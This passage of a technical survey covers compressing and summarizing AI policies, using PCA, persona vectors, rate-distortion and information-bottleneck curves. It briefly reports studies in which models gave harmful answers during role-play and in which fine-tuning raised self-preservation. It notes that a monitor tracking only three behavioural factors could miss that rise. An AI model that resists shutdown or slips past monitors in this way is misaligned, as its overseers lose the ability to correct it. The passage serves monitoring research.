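and the summary keeps the first K coefficients ξₖ and sets the rest to zero.

The squared distance between two policies in this space is Σₖ (ξₖ − ξ′ₖ)² / λₖ, where ξₖ and ξ′ₖ are their coefficients and λₖ is the kernel's eigenvalue for basis function k. Dividing by λₖ gives more weight to differences along basis functions with small eigenvalues, so the choice of kernel is another choice of weighting.

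Mazoure and colleagues first turned the policy into a table. They ran it, sorted the resulting states and actions into bins, and filled in a random choice of action for states it never visited. Then they compressed the table by one of several standard methods, including singular value decomposition (the calculation behind PCA) and Fourier analysis. In Pendulum, a task in which the agent swings a pole upright, these methods reconstructed the policy with about a tenth as many parameters as the original neural network.

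In Pendulum, Mazoure and colleagues tested reconstruction by measuring the difference in return, so the test has the limits of any comparison of returns. But they compared action distributions directly in a simpler task, where the agent picks an angle on a turntable. They measured how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, and found that the Fourier version was stable once it had about 10 components.

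Truncation also made the returns steadier. The table gives the standard deviation of the return over 100 trials, with half of the components kept.

| Task and training steps | Original policy | Truncated policy |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 2,000 | 114.5 | 84.8 |
| Pendulum, 3,000 | 333.1 | 191.8 |
| Pendulum, 4,000 | 363.6 | 273.1 |
| Pendulum, 5,000 | 182.2 | 163.3 |
| Mountain Car | 28.1 | 11.0 |

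The paper's figures and conclusion agree that the truncated policies varied less than the originals, although one sentence in the paper states that they varied at least as much. Lower variation is desirable in a controller, but it counts against the summary's fidelity, since a faithful copy would vary as much as the original. Keeping half the components is also a mild truncation, so these figures don't show what happens at a tenth of the parameters. If a policy never encountered a person while the researchers were recording it, it would act at random when it did.

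### Persona vectors and trait directions

For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or part of a word). A matrix with a column for every possible text would be too large to build, so researchers instead summarize behaviour by a few traits, such as sycophancy. They often look for these traits in the model's *activations*, the numbers its layers compute while it processes text.

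Persona vectors, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2025, are the best-known example. Each is a direction in activation space that corresponds to a trait. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) constructs such vectors from the model's average activations under prompts that call for a trait, its opposite or neither. Projecting a new activation onto the vector gives a single number, the trait score. *Neural Transparency* (2025) computes these scores from system prompts, the instructions that set up a chatbot. It checks the scores against 25 prompts per trait, written to express the trait at five levels.

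Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, credit the earlier persona work with showing that such directions can control a model's traits and that training can shift its character along them. They extended the method from single traits to whole characters. They asked three open models to play 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. In a PCA of these averages, it took 4 to 19 components to explain 70% of the variance, depending on the model. The first component separated roles close to the model's default assistant character from fantastical ones and was very similar in all three models.

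The 70% refers to variation between role averages. When Lu and colleagues measured the same persona space on 18,777 ordinary chat responses, its components explained 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in activations. They suggest that the rest reflects the content and syntax of the responses. All these figures are shares of activation variance, and the study does not convert them into shares of the variance in what the models write.

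Lu and colleagues linked a model's activations to one kind of behaviour, giving harmful answers. They started 2,750 conversations in which the model played some role, measured where its activations fell on the line from other characters to the default assistant, and then asked 440 harmful questions in each. The correlation between this position and the rate of harmful answers was between 0.39 and 0.52. Squaring the correlation shows that a straight-line fit accounts for 15% to 27% of the variance in this single trait, across conversations chosen to vary it. One reason the share isn't higher is that "angel" and "demon" are about equally far from the default assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers.

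Even a much stronger correlation would not measure the share of total behaviour explained. In the four-robot fleet, a code that records only whether a robot brakes has a correlation of 1 with braking but explains 10% of the frequency-weighted variance. Because the correlation depends only on braking, adding a thousand other habits to the matrix would leave it at 1, while the share of variance explained would fall towards zero.

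Researchers also cannot add up the shares of variance that several traits explain. According to *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025), the directions for different personality traits overlap, so variance along one is partly variance along another. Forcing them to be perpendicular made them much less effective for changing the model's behaviour. Averaging can also make a direction look better than it is. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) describes fitting trait directions to activations averaged over all characters with the same trait score, to remove individual differences. This makes the fit more stable, but a summary of behaviour would have to explain those differences too.

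One direction can still control a model's behaviour effectively while describing little of it. Lu and colleagues kept the models' activations from moving too far from the assistant end of the line, which cut harmful answers to role-play attacks by nearly 60% without lowering the models' scores on tests of ability.

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) built the closest equivalent of the behaviour matrix for language models in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*. They pushed each of three models towards one trait at a time, using instructions, examples in the prompt, fine-tuning on sample answers or reinforcement learning. A separate language model then scored the answers on every trait. This gave a matrix for each original model, with 73 to 89 altered versions as rows and 19 traits as columns.

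They analysed it with factor analysis, a method related to PCA that separates the variation traits share from the variation specific to each trait. Three factors explained about half the variance. One combined narcissism, power-seeking and sycophancy, another ranged from kindness to punitiveness, and a third combined honesty, cooperation and rule-based ethics. All three reappeared in every model with similarity scores of at least 0.92, while scores for shuffled data rarely exceeded 0.58. This is good evidence that the factors are real, although the models come from only two families.

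The half that the three factors miss includes self-preservation. A trait's loading measures how closely it follows a factor, and self-preservation's average loading was between −0.07 and 0.07 on all three. Yet benign training raised self-preservation more often than any other concerning trait. Fine-tuning a model to claim that it is sentient raised its self-preservation by 1.10 standardized units, the largest effect of its kind in the study. A monitor that tracked only the three factors could miss this increase, much as the one-component summary of the robots misses braking.

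The figure of "about half" also depends on decisions made before the analysis. Hunter and colleagues left out five traits that did not correspond to human personality, including compliance with harmful requests. They also subtracted the average shift caused by each training method, so the total excludes changes that occurred regardless of the target trait. Those changes were substantial; one model, for example, generally came to care less about the user after fine-tuning.

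In an earlier version of the experiment, the same team looked for the behavioural factors in the activations of 24 fine-tuned models. Only one of the six factors appeared there more clearly than expected by chance. Traits that were opposites in behaviour did not correspond to opposite directions in the activations, even after the team removed a shift common to all the models. For these models, at least, PCA of the activations would have been a poor substitute for PCA of behaviour.

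### Do high-variance directions matter most?

A summary that keeps the directions with the most variance relies on those directions being the important ones. The evaluator can make this roughly true for a behaviour matrix by choosing the weights, but the scale of each direction in activations is set by the network's training and doesn't necessarily match how much the direction affects the output.

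Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) tested this in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, using small networks trained to compute known features. One network received 32 binary inputs and had two outputs. The easy output copied one input, and the hard output reported whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network learned both perfectly, so both were equally part of its behaviour. But Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report in *Representation biases* that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the layer just before the outputs, while the hard one explained about 5%.

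When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the first two principal components of that layer, the network still got the easy output right every time, but its accuracy on the hard output fell to chance and stayed there until they kept at least four components. Pushing the activations along the low-variance direction also flipped the hard output without affecting the easy one.

Part of the bias comes from the order of learning, since training the hard feature first narrowed the gap. Features present in 10% of the training examples also carried less variance than equally difficult features present in 50%, though the network again computed all of them perfectly. A rare behaviour can therefore be at a double disadvantage, with little weight in the scoring data and little variance in the network.

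The bias doesn't always run in the same direction, so there is no simple correction for it. Image networks with shortcut connections between layers favoured an object's shape over its colour, although shape was the feature they learned most slowly. With some training methods, the small networks also slightly favoured the hard feature.

In larger models too, a summary can keep most of the variance and still lose much of the function. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) tested this on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by keeping only the leading principal components of the activations in the middle of the model. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, was 3,441 with 8 components, which held about 95% of the variance. It was still 145 with 256 components, which held about 99.9%. For comparison, Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, measured 29.3 for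 the intact small version of GPT-2. *Variance Is Not Importance* explains the damage by defining a direction's importance as its variance multiplied by the output's sensitivity to it, whereas PCA considers only the variance.

Quemy also tested sensitivity directly by shifting GPT-2's final-layer activations the same distance in different directions. Shifts along the eight directions with the most variance changed the model's predictions by an average of 0.12 nats of KL divergence, compared with 0.56 for eight random directions and 6.0 for the eight directions chosen for their effect on the output.

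GPT-2 is an extreme case. Quemy found that in the final layers of the Pythia and Qwen models, the directions with the most variance were roughly the ones with the most effect on the output. Middle layers can differ. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in Pythia-160M a single component holds more than 90% of the variance in five consecutive layers, compared with about 4% to 5% in untrained copies. In *Discovering Behavioral Modes in Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Using Trajectory Clustering* (2024), 13 of 64 components explain 99.9% of the variance in a policy network's activations. Such a figure therefore does not show how much of the policy those 13 components preserve.

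The remedy is to weight errors by their effect on the output. Quemy replaced the squared error ‖δ‖², where δ is the error in the activations, with δᵀGδ. The matrix G measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to changes in each direction of the activations, so the new error approximates the KL divergence between the original predictions and those made from the decoded activations. With only a few dimensions, codes trained this way preserved the predictions better than the best linear code in all six models tested. But G is an average over a sample of text, so a situation that makes up 1% of the sample gets 1% of the weight.

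## Rate-distortion and information-bottleneck curves for a policy

A fidelity score describes one summary. It doesn't show whether another code of the same size would have kept more of the behaviour, or whether a shorter code would have done as well. Rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon founded as part of information theory, addresses both questions. It gives the smallest number of bits that any code needs to keep the error below a chosen level. (Bits are not dimensions: a code that consists of a single number can carry many bits.)

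### Mutual information

The *rate* of a code is the *mutual information* between the code and whatever it summarizes. For two variables X and Y, this is

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))] = H(X) − H(X | Y).

H(X) is the entropy of X, the average number of bits needed to identify its value. H(X | Y) is the average number still needed once Y is known. The mutual information between X and Y is the difference, the average number of bits that knowing Y saves. It is zero if X and Y are independent.

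The warehouse robot drives forward 90% of the time, turns 9% and brakes 1%, so the entropy of its actions is

0.90 × 0.152 + 0.09 × 3.474 + 0.01 × 6.644 ≈ 0.516 bits.

The two-symbol summary leaves 0.047 bits of uncertainty about the action, which is the log loss of its best decoder. The mutual information between code and action is therefore 0.516 − 0.047 = 0.469 bits.

### The rate-distortion function

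Let A be the robot's action, Â the decoded action and d(a, â) the penalty for decoding a as â. The *rate-distortion function* is

R(D) = min I(A; Â), subject to an average penalty of at most D,

where the minimum covers every way of assigning decoded actions to real ones, including random assignments. Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues (2022), in *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning*, also describe its inverse, the distortion-rate function D(R), which gives the lowest penalty possible with R bits.

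On a plot of rate against the penalty D, no code can lie below the curve, and any code above it uses more bits than its accuracy requires. The curve never rises as D increases, and it is convex, so the first increases in tolerated error save the most bits and later ones save progressively less.

Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong action and 0 for a right one, so that D is the error rate. A perfect code for the robot needs R(0) = 0.516 bits. At the other end, a decoder that always predicts "drive forward" needs no bits and is wrong 10% of the time, so R(0.10) = 0. For error rates up to 2%, the curve is

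R(D) = H(A) − h(D) − D log₂ 2,

where h(D) = −D log₂ D − (1 − D) log₂ (1 − D). The two subtracted terms are the uncertainty that the code is allowed to leave. Someone who has the decoded action still doesn't know whether it is wrong, which is worth h(D) bits, or, if it is wrong, which of the other two actions was the real one, which is worth one bit. At an error rate of 1%,

R(0.01) = 0.516 − 0.081 − 0.010 = 0.425 bits.

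The two-symbol summary also has an error rate of 1%, but it uses 0.469 bits. If the engineer merges braking with driving forward instead of with turning, the error rate stays at 1% and the summary uses only 0.436 bits, because a 91-to-9 split has less entropy than a 90-to-10 split. The second code is better by these two measures, although its decoder predicts that the robot drives straight at people. It is still 0.011 bits above the rate-distortion curve, and closing that gap requires a code that compresses long runs of moments together rather than giving each moment a fixed symbol.

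### Why braking disappears first

At low error rates, each action the decoder outputs under the best code is right with probability 1 − D, and when it is wrong, the other two actions are equally likely. This leaves as much uncertainty about the policy's action as the error rate permits, so the code uses the fewest bits.

Let q be the share of moments in which the decoder outputs "brake". The robot really is braking in a share 1 − D of those moments and in a share D/2 of all the others. Since the robot brakes 1% of the time,

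0.01 = q(1 − D) + (1 − q) D/2, which gives q = (0.01 − D/2) / (1 − 3D/2).

This share reaches zero at D = 0.02. For a higher error rate it would have to be negative, which is impossible, so from that point the best code never outputs "brake". Every moment of braking is then a certain error, and the code spends its bits only on separating turning from driving forward. Between error rates of 2% and 10%, the curve becomes

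R(D) = 0.99 × [h(1/11) − h((D − 0.01) / 0.99)],

where 1/11 is the share of turning among the robot's other actions. The table shows how often the best code reproduces each action.

| Error rate allowed | Bits needed | Driving forward | Turning | Braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.516 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 0.425 | 99.9% | 94.9% | 50.3% |
| 2% | 0.354 | 99.9% | 89.8% | 0% |
| 5% | 0.193 | 99.8% | 58.0% | 0% |
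| 10% | 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

At an error rate of 1%, the code has lost half the braking. At 2% it has lost all of it, but still gets nine in ten turns right. This happens because rarer actions take more bits to identify. Identifying a moment of braking takes 6.644 bits and identifying a turn takes 3.474, but each prevents only one error. When fewer bits are available, dropping braking therefore saves almost twice as many bits per error as dropping turns. The same applies to any policy with a rare action and a penalty that treats all errors alike, and it is most worrying where the rare action prevents an accident.

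### The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm

Few policies have a formula like the robot's, so researchers usually compute the curve numerically with the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm. It takes the probability of each action, the table of penalties and a number β that sets the weight of errors relative to bits. It starts with any positive guess q(â) for how often the decoder outputs each action, then alternates between two steps.

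1. Assign decoded actions to real ones: p(â | a) = q(â) exp(−β d(a, â)) / Z(a), where Z(a) makes the probabilities add up to one.
2. Recompute how often each output occurs: q(â) = Σₐ p(a) p(â | a).

When the numbers stop changing, they give one point on the curve, and repeating the procedure for other values of β traces the rest. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2020) notes that the algorithm converges to the global optimum.

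For the robot, a β of about 5.29 gives the point with a 1% error rate. If the first guess gives each output a third of the moments, the share of "brake" falls to 1.5% after one round and 0.76% after two, and settles at 0.51%. It falls because the algorithm multiplies each output's probability by how often the decoder already uses it, so an output that becomes rare also becomes less likely to be chosen over the others. If β is below about 4.58, the share of "brake" shrinks towards zero.

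### A penalty of 1,000 for missed braking

Now suppose we assign a distortion of 1,000 to failing to reproduce braking and keep it at 1 for every other error. A perfect code still requires 0.516 bits, but the rest of the curve is very different.

The best decoder with no information now always outputs "brake". It is wrong 99% of the time, with an average distortion of 0.99. Always predicting "drive forward" would give an average distortion of 0.09 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 10.09. The original two-symbol summary is 99% accurate, but its average distortion is 10, about ten times that of always braking.

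Turning is now the first action to disappear, at an average penalty of about 0.091, where the code needs only 0.074 bits. This code reproduces nearly all the braking, mostly replaces turns with driving forward, and very occasionally outputs "brake" in an open aisle. With the equal penalty, however, no optimal code of 0.354 bits or less ever outputs "brake". As the allowed average penalty rises, the weighted code brakes unnecessarily more often, until at 0.99 it always brakes.

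A weight of about 2, far below 1,000, is enough to change the order so that turning disappears before braking. This threshold matches the ratio of the bits needed to preserve each action. A weight above 90 makes "brake" the best output when no information is available. The exact weight may therefore matter less than using unequal penalties, at least in determining which action the code loses first.

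### The information bottleneck

So far the code has summarized the robot's action. A state-level code starts from the state, much of which is irrelevant to the action. Suppose the robot's log also records which of eight equally busy aisles it is in. This adds 3 bits to the state 90% of the time, or 2.7 bits on average, but does not affect whether the robot drives forward.

The *information bottleneck*, which Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek introduced in 1999, separates the two quantities. For a state S, an action A and a code T computed from the state, it finds

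F(r) = max I(A; T), subject to I(S; T) ≤ r.

The code should carry as much information as possible about the action while carrying at most r bits about the state. The evaluator doesn't have to choose a table of penalties, as in rate-distortion theory. To explain the appeal, Abel gives the example of images, where small changes such as a rotation can alter almost every pixel without affecting the content that matters.

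The table compares five codes for the robot. One of them records the action except in a random 9.1% of moments, when it records a blank.

| Code | Bits about the state | Bits about the action | Braking moments identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full state, including which aisle | 3.216 | 0.516 | 100% |
| Action | 0.516 | 0.516 | 100% |
| Action, with random blanks | 0.469 | 0.469 | 91% |
| Aisle or not | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0% |
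| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0% |

"Aisle or not" keeps 0.469 of the 0.516 bits about the action, or 91%, and everything it records about the state is relevant to the action. The code with random blanks has exactly the same scores, but it identifies braking 91% of the time, while "aisle or not" never identifies it.

Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, explain why this happens. If the policy is deterministic, the action is a function of the state. A code can't carry more information about the action than it carries about the state, or more than the entropy of the action, and both limits are attainable. The curve is therefore a straight line with a slope of 1, up to 0.516 bits for the robot, and flat after that. Every point on the sloping part can be reached by a trivial code that randomly either copies the action or records nothing,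 so reaching the curve is no evidence that a code captures useful structure in the behaviour.

The error-rate curve for the same robot bends, so it determines which behaviour to lose, though the choice may be a bad one. The information bottleneck uses a different penalty, the KL divergence between the agent's action probabilities and the best prediction of them from the code. If the policy is deterministic, each bit removed from an efficient code raises this penalty by exactly one bit, whichever action the bit concerned.

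The bottleneck curve of a deterministic policy is also hard to trace in practice. Researchers usually trace the curve by maximizing I(A; T) − β I(S; T) for different values of β, where β is now the weight on information about the state. For a deterministic policy, every β between 0 and 1 gives the same solution, a complete copy of the action, and at β = 1 all points on the sloped part of the curve score equally well. Kolchinsky and colleagues propose a different objective that recovers the whole curve. They also show that a little randomness in the policy helps very little. If the policy is within a small distance ε of deterministic, all the solutions lie within about ε log(1/ε) of the corner where the slope meets the flat part.

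Their result may explain an experiment that Abel found puzzling. In the Four Rooms task, an agent starts in one corner of an 11 × 11 grid with internal walls and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the opposite corner. Abel compressed the states while trying to preserve the actions of an expert, which followed the optimal policy but took a random action 5% of the time. Without this randomness, the KL divergence could have been infinite. In this work β multiplies the loss of information about the action, so a higher value favours fidelity. When the code could assign states to groups at random, the decoded policy hardly improved until β reached 1, and then it nearly matched the expert. Abel conjectured that random codes are harder to optimize, but for a nearly deterministic policy the best solution should jump from an empty code to an almost complete copy at about that value anyway.

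The version with fixed groups improved more gradually when β was below 1, perhaps because the algorithm can stop at a local optimum. Over 500 runs, two groups of states were enough for a policy with nearly as high an expected value as the expert's, while a single group lost about 0.45. This result doesn't measure how often the policy chooses the expert's action. In one example, β = 1 produced four groups, which corresponded roughly to the four directions of movement. Higher values of β produced many more groups without improving the policy.

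### Keeping only what changes the best action

An evaluator who cares about consequences can use lost value as the penalty. *Support sufficiency as action-sufficient compression* (Walsh, 2026) defines the *regret* of an action as how far its expected value falls below that of the best action in the same state. The *rate-regret function* is the smallest number of bits about the state that a decision needs to keep the average regret below ε.

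With no regret allowed, a code can merge two states exactly when they have the same best action. Merging states with different best actions, such as the robot's junctions and people, forces a wrong choice in at least one of them. When each state has a single best action, the minimum rate is therefore the entropy of the best action, however detailed the states are. For the robot this is 0.516 bits, assuming that it always acts correctly, and the code can drop the 2.7 bits about which aisle it is in.

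Walsh illustrates the rule with a system that is 90% confident of its conclusion in two situations, one where its evidence comes from a clean source and one where it comes from a fragile source. The values of its options are as follows:

| Source of the evidence | Act | Verify first | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Fragile | −0.10 | 0.35 | 0 |

A summary that records only the confidence merges the two situations. If they are equally common, the best single choice is always to verify, which yields 0.35 on average. Recording the source as well raises the average to 0.425, so omitting that bit lowers the average by 0.075 per decision.

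When some regret is acceptable, the solution has the same form as in the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, with regret in place of error. If the robot's regret is 1 for turning wrongly and 1,000 for failing to brake, the weighted calculation above already gives a rate-regret curve. Walsh also shows that, for any code with an average regret of at most ε, the probability that the agent is in a state where the best action beats all others by at least γ and chooses wrongly is at most ε/γ. If the robot's average regret is 0.5, it can fail to brake in at most 0.5 / 1,000 = 0.05% of all moments, or 5% of its encounters with people.

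When merging states, an evaluator has to check the regret of the whole group, because checking two states at a time can miss a problem. State A may be close enough to state B to merge, and B to C, while merging all three gives too much regret.

Walsh presents these results as an application of established theory, and Abel discusses essentially the same grouping of states by best action. Abel adds that this grouping can make learning harder for an agent that must use the merged states, and that it doesn't exist for an expert that randomizes. The formula covers a single decision, but in a longer task, information that doesn't affect the current action can still matter if the agent stores it and uses it later.

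Like return, regret measures performance rather than fidelity, because it compares the decoded action with the best action, not with the agent's. If the robot wrongly turns in front of people when it should brake, a zero-regret code would decode "brake" and conceal the fault. When two actions are tied for best, regret is zero for either one, even if the agent always takes the same one.

### Policy complexity and measured frontiers

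The mutual information between states and actions, I(S; A), is called *policy complexity*. It measures how much an agent's choices depend on its situation. *Policy complexity suppresses dopamine responses* defines the contribution of a single choice, its *policy cost*, as log [P(a | s) / P(a)], where P(a) is how often the agent takes the action overall. For the robot, this is the number of bits needed to identify each action, so braking has the highest policy cost.

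A *reward-complexity frontier* gives the highest reward available at each level of complexity. Arumugam and colleagues point out that in sequential tasks it is not quite a rate-distortion curve. The value of an action depends on what the policy does afterwards, and the policy also affects which states occur, so both the penalty and the source of the data can change while the algorithm searches for the best policy.

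Psychologists use such frontiers to study whether people and animals simplify their behaviour. *Policy complexity suppresses dopamine responses* describes mice that turned a wheel to report whether a striped pattern was on the left or right of a screen. The pattern's contrast varied, and in some blocks of trials one side earned a larger reward. The researchers computed the optimal frontier with the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm. The best policy at a given complexity chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp[βQ(s, a) + log P(a)], where Q(s, a) is the average reward for action a in state s. The log P(a) term makes already common actions more likely.

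Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, report that human participants also preferred simpler policies across a set of tasks. They favoured actions that were frequent overall, and so discarded some information about the current state. They did this more when the best action was the same in several states, and more as their memory load increased. Models without this form of compression couldn't account for the results. The robot's curve predicts the same tendency for a code that uses few bits, although people's choices also reflect the rewards, which the error-rate curve doesn't measure.

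Wu and Sims (2026), in *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning*, built the same penalty into a learning algorithm. At each step, their agent's reward falls by β times the policy cost, so a higher β now means a simpler policy. They used two grid tasks. In Frozen Lake, an 8 × 8 grid, the agent gains 10 for reaching the goal, and loses 10 for falling into a hole and 1 for each step. In Cliff Walking, a 4 × 12 grid, it loses 1 for each step and 100 for falling off the cliff. For each value of β between 0 and 5, they trained agents with 50 random seeds for 1,000 episodes and tested them for 100 more.

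In both tasks, more complex policies earned higher returns. As β increased, most states came to share the same action preferences, but the policy cost stayed high near holes and along the narrow path above the cliff. Wu and Sims interpret this cost as a prediction of reaction time, with slower decisions in those places. The result also shows that a large enough penalty can preserve unusual actions in dangerous states, as in the weighted version of the robot's curve. The study used simulations and did not fit the model to human data. According to its text, the simple policies varied most between seeds, but according to the caption for Cliff Walking, the complex ones did.

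*Robust Predictable Control* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) compares several methods at the same rate. In the method it introduces, also called robust predictable control, the agent predicts its next code from its current code and action, and only the bits it fails to predict count toward the rate. With a limit of 0.3 bits per observation on Walker, a simulated walking robot, this method achieved a return of 3,562. A bottleneck with a recurrent network, which can also use earlier observations, achieved 1,978, and bottlenecks that compressed each observation separately achieved about 530. A comparable reduction in bits may be possible for the warehouse robot. The figure of 0.516 bits treats every moment as separate, but if the robot drives forward for minutes at a time, its previous action already predicts most of the next one.

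These agents also changed their behaviour to use fewer bits. In one simulated driving task, compressed policies overtook fewer cars, and in another they left a longer gap to the car ahead. The number of bits per observation rose when another car was within 15 metres, so keeping a distance saved bits. The frontiers of Wu and Sims and of Eysenbach and colleagues therefore describe what new policies can achieve under an information limit, not how much of an existing policy a summary loses. Measuring that loss requires keeping the original policy fixed, as Abel's experiment did with the expert.

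Saanum, Éltető and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors*, combine reward and information into one figure, the return divided by the entropy of the actions. They compared four agents on eight simulated control tasks. An agent that learned to make its own action sequences predictable had the best ratio in five tasks, and one that used an off-the-shelf file-compression algorithm to judge the simplicity of its actions had the best ratio in the other three. But in the hopper, cheetah and walker tasks, the first agent earned only about 75% of the second's return. The ratio favours agents that use very little information, and an agent that always took the same action and earned any positive return would have an infinite ratio. Reporting the full frontier, or at least both the return and the entropy, is more informative.

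The size of a reported saving also depends on its unit. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* reports how much information about states and actions remained in the first abstraction that led to an optimal policy. The figures were 31.8% in Four Rooms, 15.9% in Taxi, where the agent carries passengers, and 13.3% in DoorKey, where it has to fetch a key. These percentages are shares of an effective number of state-action pairs, which is 2 to the power of the mutual information. Four Rooms has 1,664 pairs, or at most 10.7 bits, and the abstraction keeps about 9.0 bits, which is about 85% of the maximum. The corresponding figures for Taxi and DoorKey are about 77% and 71%.

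Abel's abstraction sorts the states of another version of Four Rooms into two groups, so it carries at most one bit, compared with 9.0 bits for the other abstraction. Most of the difference probably comes from what each was penalized for losing. Abel's had to preserve only the expert's choice of action, while the other had to preserve the rewards and next states that follow from each action.

### Why the bits are hard to measure

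The robot's curve is exact because the robot has three actions with known probabilities. In realistic cases the evaluator has to estimate mutual information from data, which quickly gets harder as the number of dimensions grows. An estimate based on counts requires many observations of each combination of values, but with camera images, almost every state in a log occurs only once.

Suppose the robot ignored its camera and chose its actions at random, still driving forward 90% of the time, turning 9% and braking 1%. The true mutual information between image and action would be zero. But if no image repeats, each one appears in the log with only one action. The policy then looks deterministic, and the mutual information estimated from the counts is 0.516 bits, the full entropy of the actions. Kolchinsky and colleagues note the same effect in training data for image classifiers, where each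 input usually occurs once and so has only one label.

If the state and the code are both continuous and the encoder adds no noise, their mutual information can be infinite. The evaluator then has to add noise to the code or round it, and the amount of noise or rounding affects the measured mutual information.

Researchers therefore tend to compute bounds. A common *upper bound* on the rate compares the encoder with a simple reference distribution m over codes:

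I(S; T) ≤ E[log₂ (p(t | s) / m(t))].

The bound holds for any reference distribution m, and it exceeds the true rate by the KL divergence between the true distribution of codes and m. For the symbols "aisle" and "not aisle", a reference that gives each a probability of one half produces a bound of 1 bit, while the true rate is 0.469 bits. A reference of 90% and 10% makes the bound exact. Abel used such a bound to compress images from Breakout into a 25-dimensional code, because the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm would have needed a list of all possible screens. The policy decoded from that code performed worse than the expert, and Abel suggests that a larger code might close the gap.

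Wu and Sims's measure of complexity is also an upper bound on the mutual information if their running average of the agent's actions differs from the true frequencies. Saanum and colleagues use the corresponding bound for actions during training. For their trained agents, which act deterministically, they approximate the mutual information by the entropy of the actions.

A *lower bound* on the information about the action comes from training a decoder:

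I(A; T) ≥ H(A) − L,

where L is the decoder's expected log loss. For the two-symbol summary, the best decoder's loss of 0.047 bits makes the bound exact at 0.469. A decoder that gives turning and braking 50% each after "not aisle" loses 0.1 bits and lowers the bound to 0.416, and one that rules out braking makes the bound useless. Contrastive methods also give lower bounds. They train a network to pick the real state-code pair out of a batch of N, and their estimate can never exceed log₂ N bits. A batch of 1,024 can therefore show at most 10 bits, however many the code carries.

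The two main bounds can both make a summary look worse than it is. The upper bound can overstate the length of the code, and the lower bound can understate how informative the code is about the action. A summary may therefore be closer to the ideal curve than its scores suggest, and a poor score may reflect a weak decoder or a bad reference distribution. Avoiding overly favourable scores still requires enough fresh data, because an overfitted decoder can have a misleadingly low loss on its training examples.

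The bounds also complicate comparisons between methods. Eysenbach and colleagues used a learned prediction as the reference distribution, which makes their bound tighter than one with a fixed reference. At a nominal 0.3 bits per observation, their agent may therefore actually have received more information than the agents it beat. Part of its advantage on Walker could come from the tighter bound, and the rest from a policy that needs less information.

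## Why few dimensions need not mean strong compression

Researchers who build policy-level codes usually report the number of dimensions, k, and not the number of bits. A code with few dimensions can still hold many bits, because each dimension is a real number and can carry as much information as its precision allows.

In the fleet of four warehouse robots, the first PCA component explains 90% of the variance, and reproducing all four policies takes two components. But an engineer could explain 100% with one number by labelling the robots 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and giving the decoder a table that lists the policy for each label. This works for any finite set of policies, because each policy can have its own number.

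The decoder doesn't even need a table. Li and colleagues trained HalfCheetah agents whose networks have about 72,000 parameters, judging by their layer sizes. At 32 bits per parameter, someone could write a whole network as one number with about 690,000 decimal places. A short program could split that number back into parameters and reproduce the agent exactly, so a summary with one dimension can still take 2.3 million bits.

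The training-step number is a much shorter code. Each HalfCheetah training run produced 300 checkpoints. Suppose a decoder stores all 300 and returns checkpoint 150 when it receives the code "150". This one-dimensional code needs only log₂ 300 ≈ 8.2 bits and reproduces each checkpoint's behaviour exactly in every state. But the decoder contains the entire run, about 21.6 million numbers, so there is no compression.

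### Four remedies

One remedy is to round the code or add noise to it. If each of the k numbers is rounded to b bits, the code carries at most kb bits. With normally distributed noise, each number carries at most ½ log₂(1 + V/W) bits, where V is the variance of the codes and W is the variance of the noise. That is about 3.3 bits if the standard deviation of the codes is ten times that of the noise. The long decimal stops working as a code because all but its first few digits are lost. The step number still works after rounding, since an ordinary 32-bit number can hold over four billion labels. Even if noise shifts it by ten steps, the decoder returns a checkpoint from nearly the same stage of training, which often behaves much the same.

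Counting the decoder's length shows that neither code compresses the policies. The evaluator adds up the bits needed to write down the decoder, the codes and any corrections, then compares the total with the bits needed to store the policies directly. Storing the 300 checkpoints directly takes about 690 million bits. The step-number decoder takes the same 690 million, plus the codes, and the 300 long decimals also take 690 million. Published compression ratios often leave out the decoder. For example, the ratio of 121,801 to 1 that Tenedini and colleagues report compares a policy's parameters with its code alone.

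A neural network has no single agreed description length. Thirty-two bits per parameter is often too many, since many networks still work after their parameters are rounded. Any particular count is an upper limit, so a small total is good evidence of compression, but a large one may only reflect an inefficient encoding of the decoder.

An evaluator can also restrict the decoder to simple functions, such as the linear ones in PCA. A linear decoder can't use the four robots' labels as a lookup table, and it can represent a training run by its step number only if every action probability changes linearly with that number. But it can also miss a simple description that does exist. If robots differ only in the direction they drive, and every angle θ is equally likely, one number describes each robot completely. The actions (cos θ, sin θ) lie on a circle, however, so the best linear code with one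 number explains only 50% of the variance. Reports of k should therefore describe the decoder used.

Finally, the evaluator can encode and decode policies that were not used to build the decoder. A table with four labels has no entry for a fifth robot. The step-number decoder is likely to fail on a new training run, because the policy at step 150 of that run may behave quite differently from the stored policy at step 150. Leaving out alternate checkpoints from the same run is a much easier test, since the decoder can score well by returning a neighbouring checkpoint.

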